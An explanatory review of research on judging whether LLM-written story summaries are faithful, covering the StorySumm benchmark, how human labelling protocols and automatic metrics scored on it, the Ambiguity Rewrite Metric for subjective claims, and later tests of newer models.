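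When precision matters most, *StorySumm* recommends checking each sentence or claim separately. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), a later study of summaries outside fiction, gives another reason to do this. It used four collections in which people had given each summary a single label. Five LLMs judged every sentence, and the researchers compared the human labels with the average and the lowest of each summary's sentence scores. In principle, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful, so the labels should follow the lowest score. They followed the average more closely for all five LLMs in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. People seem to pass a summary if most of it is right. This may be why the StorySumm researchers, who labelled whole summaries, passed 11 that workers checking individual sentences rejected.

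When it matters more to find every error, the team recommends adding a protocol like the hybrid and then filtering out the false alarms. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on an existing dataset in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. An LLM proposed errors that the original annotators might have missed, and the researchers decided which were real. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, and revealed errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the dataset had labelled consistent. By judging the proposals themselves, the researchers avoided relying on hired workers, who might be persuaded by a confident but wrong suggestion. They still had to discard 181 examples because they could not tell whether the proposed errors were real.

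### Whether newer models' errors are harder to spot

In the annotator labels, 15 of the 20 unfaithful summaries by the newer models were hard, compared with 6 of the 15 by the older models. Subbiah and colleagues take this as a sign that errors will become harder to detect with each generation of models.

The evidence for this is weak. In the expanded labels, which the team considers more complete, 25 of the newer models' 35 unfaithful summaries were hard (71%), compared with 15 of the older models' 25 (60%). With so few summaries, this gap could easily be due to chance. The two groups of models also summarized different stories. The newer models were given longer ones (an average of 849 words, compared with 610) and wrote longer summaries, so checkers had more details to compare. Separating the effect of the model from that of the story would require both generations to summarize the same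 stories.

The same problem affects the overall rates. By the expanded labels, 56% of the newer models' summaries were unfaithful, compared with 76% of the older models'. The newer models may have had easier stories to summarize, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily show progress.

### Limits of the benchmark

StorySumm has only 96 summaries of 32 stories, and one misleading passage can cause errors in all three models' summaries, as the story of the mother's ghost shows. Amateurs wrote the stories, and some passages are unintentionally confusing or ambiguous. When a summary gets such a passage wrong, the story may be partly to blame. The researchers removed stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on, so the benchmark leaves out some of the most disputed cases.

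Each protocol also depended on just three people, and a different three might have given different labels. In a follow-up, *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) had three Upwork workers judge sentences from some of the same summaries. All three gave the same label to 73% of the sentences. The original workers' kappa of 0.85 is possible only if all three agree on at least 85% of sentences, so their near-perfect agreement did not carry over to the new group. The follow-up also found that most of the sentences labelled unfaithful in StorySumm were open to interpretation.

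## Automatic checks on StorySumm and claims on which readers disagree, 2024–2026

StorySumm is mainly a test for automatic metrics. Each metric labels a summary as faithful or unfaithful to its story, and Subbiah and colleagues compare these labels with human ones. Their 2024 results are based on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-3 and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral.

### Results against the expanded gold labels

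The gold labels call 36 of the 96 summaries faithful and 60 unfaithful, so a metric that rejected every summary would be right 62.5% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers use balanced accuracy, which averages a metric's success on the two groups:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (faithful summaries passed / 36 + unfaithful summaries caught / 60)

The claim-by-claim method from FABLES, with GPT-4 judging the claims, passed 26 of the 36 faithful summaries (72.2%) and caught 35 of the 60 unfaithful ones (58.3%). Its score, the average of these two rates, was 65.3%, the best of any metric the team ran on all 96 summaries. Passing every summary, rejecting every summary or, on average, guessing at random would score 50%.

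| Metric | Faithful summaries passed (of 36) | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 60) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLES with GPT-4 | 26 | 35 | 65.3% |
| GPT-4, verdict only | 29 | 21 | 57.8% |
| Claude-3, reasoning first | 35 | 9 | 56.1% |
| Claude-3, verdict only | 36 | 5 | 54.2% |
| Mixtral, verdict only | 36 | 4 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 35 | 5 | 52.8% |
| Mixtral, reasoning first | 36 | 3 | 52.5% |
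| MiniCheck | 5 | 48 | 46.9% |

Most of the prompted models judged nearly every summary faithful. When GPT-4 wrote a few sentences of reasoning before its verdict, it passed 35 of the 36 faithful summaries but caught only 5 of the 60 unfaithful ones, compared with 21 when it gave only a verdict. Reasoning first helped Claude-3 slightly, so the effect was not consistent across models.

MiniCheck failed in the opposite way, calling only 18% of all the summaries faithful. It caught 80% of the unfaithful summaries, but only because it rejected most summaries of either kind. It scored below 50% because it rejected an even larger share of the faithful ones, 86%.

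Estimates of how faithful a summarizer is therefore depend heavily on the metric. The share of summaries rated faithful would be 97% using Mixtral's reasoning-first verdicts and 18% using MiniCheck's, compared with 37.5% in the gold labels.

FABLES rejected 45 of the 96 summaries, although it had approved almost every claim in *Reading Subtext*. The difference arises partly because a single rejected claim fails the whole summary. A checker that rejected 3% of claims at random would fail about 46% of summaries with 20 claims each. Random rejections would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and FABLES did better than that. But balanced accuracy only measures verdicts on whole summaries, so a metric gets credit for rejecting an unfaithful summary even if it flags the wrong sentence.

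UniEval and AlignScore give each summary a score, so the researchers had to choose a passing threshold. They tuned it on the 33 validation summaries, which older models wrote, then applied it to the 63 test summaries. UniEval fell from 69.2% on the validation set to 54.3% on the test set, and AlignScore from 63.3% to 54.6%. UniEval's threshold was too strict for the newer models' summaries, so only 8 of the 28 faithful ones passed. Only 8 of the validation summaries are faithful, which is very few for tuning a threshold. FABLES, which needs no threshold, performed about the same on both sets (65.3% and 63.2%).

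The appendix of *StorySumm* gives lower figures for UniEval, 59.5% and 45.4%. There, UniEval passes the same share of summaries as when the team scored it against the annotator labels, so the researchers probably kept the threshold they had tuned on those labels. In both sets of figures, UniEval scores about 14 or 15 points lower on the newer models' summaries.

None of these scores is precise. With 36 summaries in one group and 60 in the other, the 95% margin of error on FABLES's 65.3% is about 10 points either way. The true margin is probably wider because three summaries share each story. FABLES's lead over GPT-4's plain verdict could be due to chance.

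### How incomplete labels flatter a metric

The researchers also scored the metrics against the sentence workers' labels, which miss 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. By those labels, FABLES scored 67.1% and the three authors who had served as expert labellers scored 68.7%. Both caught 24 of the 35 summaries that the workers had labelled unfaithful. FABLES passed 40 of the 61 labelled faithful, and the experts passed 42. From these labels alone, a reader might conclude that FABLES was about as good as an expert.

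Under the gold labels, the 19 summaries that the authors rejected and the workers passed no longer count as false alarms, and the authors' score rises to 85.8%. Of the 25 unfaithful summaries that the gold labels add, FABLES caught 11, which had been among its 21 apparent false alarms. It missed the other 14, so its score falls slightly.

| | FABLES | Authors | Sentence workers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
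| Balanced accuracy, annotator labels | 67.1% | 68.7% | (source of the labels) | 61.9% |
| Balanced accuracy, gold labels | 65.3% | 85.8% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Unfaithful summaries caught (of 60) | 35 | 43 | 35 | 50 |
| Faithful summaries passed (of 36) | 26 | 36, by the merging rule | 36, by the merging rule | 21 |

The 20-point gap between FABLES and the authors overstates the difference, because the merging rule automatically gives the authors and the sentence workers 100% on the faithful summaries. The sentence workers caught the same number of unfaithful summaries as FABLES, so their entire 14-point lead comes from this rule.

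Two comparisons are fairer. On unfaithful summaries alone, the authors caught 72% and FABLES caught 58%, a gap of 13 points. The hybrid protocol, the only human one that could have false alarms, scored 70.8%, less than 6 points above FABLES. Even this comparison slightly favors the hybrid, because the gold labels include the real errors it found. The researchers report no similar review of FABLES's rejections, and some of FABLES's ten remaining false alarms may be real errors that every human group missed. The authors were probably better checkers than FABLES in 2024, but StorySumm cannot show by how much.

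### Claims that readers can judge either way

Balanced accuracy requires a correct label for every summary. The follow-up study *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, which Subbiah and colleagues presented at EMNLP in November 2025, questions whether every summary has one. The title refers to the last scene of the film *Inception*, in which the hero spins a top that will fall if he is awake and keep spinning if he is dreaming. The film ends before the audience sees which happens. A summary that says the top is about to fall is neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful.

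One StorySumm summary describes an alien abduction, but the story mentions only a "strange figure". Many readers take the figure to be an alien, while others object that the story never says so. Neither group has misread the text, and more annotators or better training would not settle the disagreement. The study, which treats each summary sentence as one claim, calls such claims ambiguous or subjective.

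Two of the researchers read the original annotators' disagreements and explanations and sorted the causes into four types. A short story they wrote for one of their prompts illustrates the first three. In it, Shelly's dog almost eats an injured squirrel, she takes the squirrel home in her pocket, and a vet advises her on how to nurse it.

- **Wording.** The summary uses a phrase whose meaning only partly overlaps with the story's, such as saying that the dog's "prey drive is activated".
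- **Detail.** The summary assumes something small that the story doesn't state, such as that the squirrel is "little" and "fluffy".
- **Causation.** The summary leaves out an important cause. "She figures out how to nurse it back to health" omits the vet.
- **Explicit.** The summary states outright what the story deliberately leaves open or only implies, as with the aliens.

Wording was the most common type of ambiguity in StorySumm, and explicit interpretation was the least common. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that summarizers introduce most of the ambiguity by accident. They left out a small fifth group of claims that could not be judged because the story itself was too confusing.

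To find out whether readers disagree only about summaries written by LLMs, the team had three computer science graduate students each summarize five stories, 15 in all. Three Upwork workers then judged the 108 sentences in these summaries. All three gave the same label to 76% of them, compared with 73% of the sentences in the models' summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). People also seem to write summary sentences that readers disagree about, though the students were not professional writers or critics, and a small study could miss a modest difference.

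The researchers also tested whether the four types of ambiguity cause disagreement. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, add one type to clear sentences or remove it from ambiguous ones. All three workers agreed on 27% of the sentences meant to be ambiguous and 56% of those meant to be clear, a significant difference. But they agreed on far more of the ordinary summary sentences, 73%. Subbiah and colleagues attribute many of the remaining disagreements to annotator error, so disagreement is only a rough measure of ambiguity.

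In *NarraBench*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2026) survey existing tests of narrative understanding and estimate that they capture only 27% of narrative tasks well. They call for more benchmarks that cover aspects of a story with no single correct answer.

### The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric

The 2025 study proposes to measure how much a claim needs to change before readers can agree on it. The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric (ARM) works as follows:

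1. An LLM receives the story, the summary and one sentence from the summary.
2. The prompt tells it to rewrite the sentence if it is inconsistent with the story or contains any of the four types of ambiguity, changing as little as possible. It should repeat an accurate sentence unchanged, and also leave commentary alone.
3. If the output is identical to the original, the metric labels the sentence objective. Otherwise it labels it subjective.
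4. The edit distance gives the size of the change. This is the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Changing "Aliens take the man" to "Strange figures take the man" has a distance of 2, one replacement and one insertion.
5. The model can also explain its changes, and the number of separate points in the explanation is a third measure.

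The rewrite shows a reader which words caused the problem and offers a replacement, which a yes-or-no label cannot do.

The team tested the rewrites on Upwork workers, again in groups of three. The workers saw each claim in its summary, either in the original wording or as Claude 3.5 had rewritten it, and judged whether the claim was faithful. They then saw the other version and chose the better of the two.

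| | Original claims | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|
| All three workers agreed on the label | 36% | 57% |
| At least two judged the claim faithful | 20% | 89% |
| Version preferred | 23% | 77% |

Subbiah and colleagues do not state how many claims they used, in the paper or its appendix. Their percentages are consistent with 91 claims, 44 shown in the original wording and 47 as rewrites. In that case, all three workers agreed on 16 of the 44 originals and 27 of the 47 rewrites, so they still disagreed about more than four in ten rewrites. The improvement in agreement is statistically significant but rests on few claims. Claude had also chosen the originals for rewriting, which explains why agreement on them was only half that on StorySumm sentences in general.

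The workers also rated the points in Claude's explanations. By majority vote, they judged 69% important to their preference and fewer than 1% wrong. They rated explanations only for the rewrites they had preferred, which makes these figures look better than they would for all rewrites.

ARM was less clearly successful at detecting subjective claims. With Claude 3.5, it had a balanced accuracy of 69% against the researchers' own labels. Few-shot prompting, which asked Claude directly whether a claim was objective and gave it a few worked examples, scored 66%. But ARM had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for subjective and objective claims) of only 0.53, compared with 0.62 for few-shot prompting.

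The two measures disagree because ARM flags too much. It rewrote 341 of StorySumm's 568 sentences, or 60%. Together, the published scores suggest that only about a fifth of the sentences were subjective, and that ARM flagged around nine in ten of these but also about half of the rest. Some of the other sentences it flagged were plainly wrong, and the model was prompted to fix those too. Counting detections of either problem as correct raised balanced accuracy only to 70%.

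ARM also scored 68% against StorySumm's labels for the faithfulness of individual sentences. FABLES's 65.3% is for whole summaries, so the two scores are not comparable. The average summary has about six sentences, and if one rewritten sentence were enough to reject a summary, ARM would probably reject nearly all of them.

The amount of rewriting depends heavily on the model and the prompt. GPT-4 rewrote 486 sentences when the prompt mentioned only subjectivity and 203 with the full ARM prompt. Claude's edits were more than twice as large as GPT-4's on average. Comparing edit distances is therefore of little use unless the same model and prompt produced all the rewrites, and the study does not test whether larger distances correspond to worse claims. The workers rated rewrites made with the subjectivity prompt, whereas the 69% figure comes from the full ARM prompt.

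ARM can also penalize interpretation that a writer would welcome, because its prompt treats stating an implied conclusion as a fault. For the *Reading Subtext* story whose narrator dies of cold on the summit, a summary that reported the death would be correct by the writer's standard, but ARM might replace that statement with a vaguer one about the cold. Keeping to the story's own words is an easy way to get readers to agree, but it makes the summary less useful to someone who missed what the story implied.

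Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that explicit interpretation "may be okay" when a summary is supposed to interpret the story, but they consider the other three types always undesirable. Explicit interpretation was the rarest type in StorySumm, so the problem probably affects few sentences there, but it could affect many in literary fiction that relies on subtext. The workers preferred the rewrites, but they had not written the stories, so their preference doesn't resolve the objection. A test in which the stories' writers judged the rewrites would resolve it.

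### Tests of newer models

A search of recent preprints found no results on whole StorySumm summaries for any model released after 2024. The scores above therefore apply to GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and don't show how well 2026 models would do. Other research has tested newer models on fiction, mostly by having them write summaries.

The most relevant study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), compares human summarizers with five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5). One of its five datasets consists of Chinese web novels with summaries by human editors. For each text, three native speakers of Chinese rated the editor's summary and the five models' summaries from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them.

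The models might have seen the editors' summaries in training, so the researchers also hired people to write new ones for 24 of the texts, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. On those texts, the editors' summaries scored 0.34 points higher for faithfulness than the models' average, and the new ones scored 0.38 points higher. *Reading Subtext* had no human summaries for comparison, so this is useful evidence that people still had an advantage in the first half of 2026. But the sample is small, and Chinese web novels differ from the short stories that the Columbia group studied.

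An automatic check gave a similar result. Liu and colleagues ran four methods that split a summary into claims and had GPT-5.4 verify each claim against the novel. The average score, roughly the share of claims judged supported, was 0.843 for the editors' summaries and between 0.771 and 0.789 for the models'. Claim-by-claim checking produced many false alarms on StorySumm, so the difference between editors and models is more informative than either score. GPT-5.4 was also one of the summarizers, but a bias toward its own work would have reduced the editors' lead.

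The study also used the five models as judges. Given two summaries of the same text, they chose the one that the human majority considered more faithful in 73% to 83% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. This apparent improvement on the weak correlations in *Reading Subtext* may not mean that the models judge stories better, because the figures combine the novels with news, legal texts, science articles and recorded talks, and choosing the better of two summaries is easier than finding the one false detail in a good summary.

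A checker also has to find the relevant part of the story. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, gave models one chapter of a novel at a time and asked which sentences of a plot summary described it. They compared the answers with 172 matches that two experts had agreed on for four novels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 88 out of 100, GPT-5.2 reached 83, and the much older GPT-4o reached 82. Matching sentences by word overlap scored only 22. Even the strong recent models linked some sentences to the wrong chapters or missed the right ones, and the task did not include judging whether the sentences were true.

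Films present a related difficulty, because subtitles don't show who is speaking or what happens on screen. Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026), in *CineSubBench*, had nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reconstruct the plots of 1,012 films from their subtitles. The models recovered the basic premise more reliably than the full sequence of events. Another LLM graded the answers against existing plot descriptions, so a synopsis could lose points for omitting an event as well as for getting one wrong.
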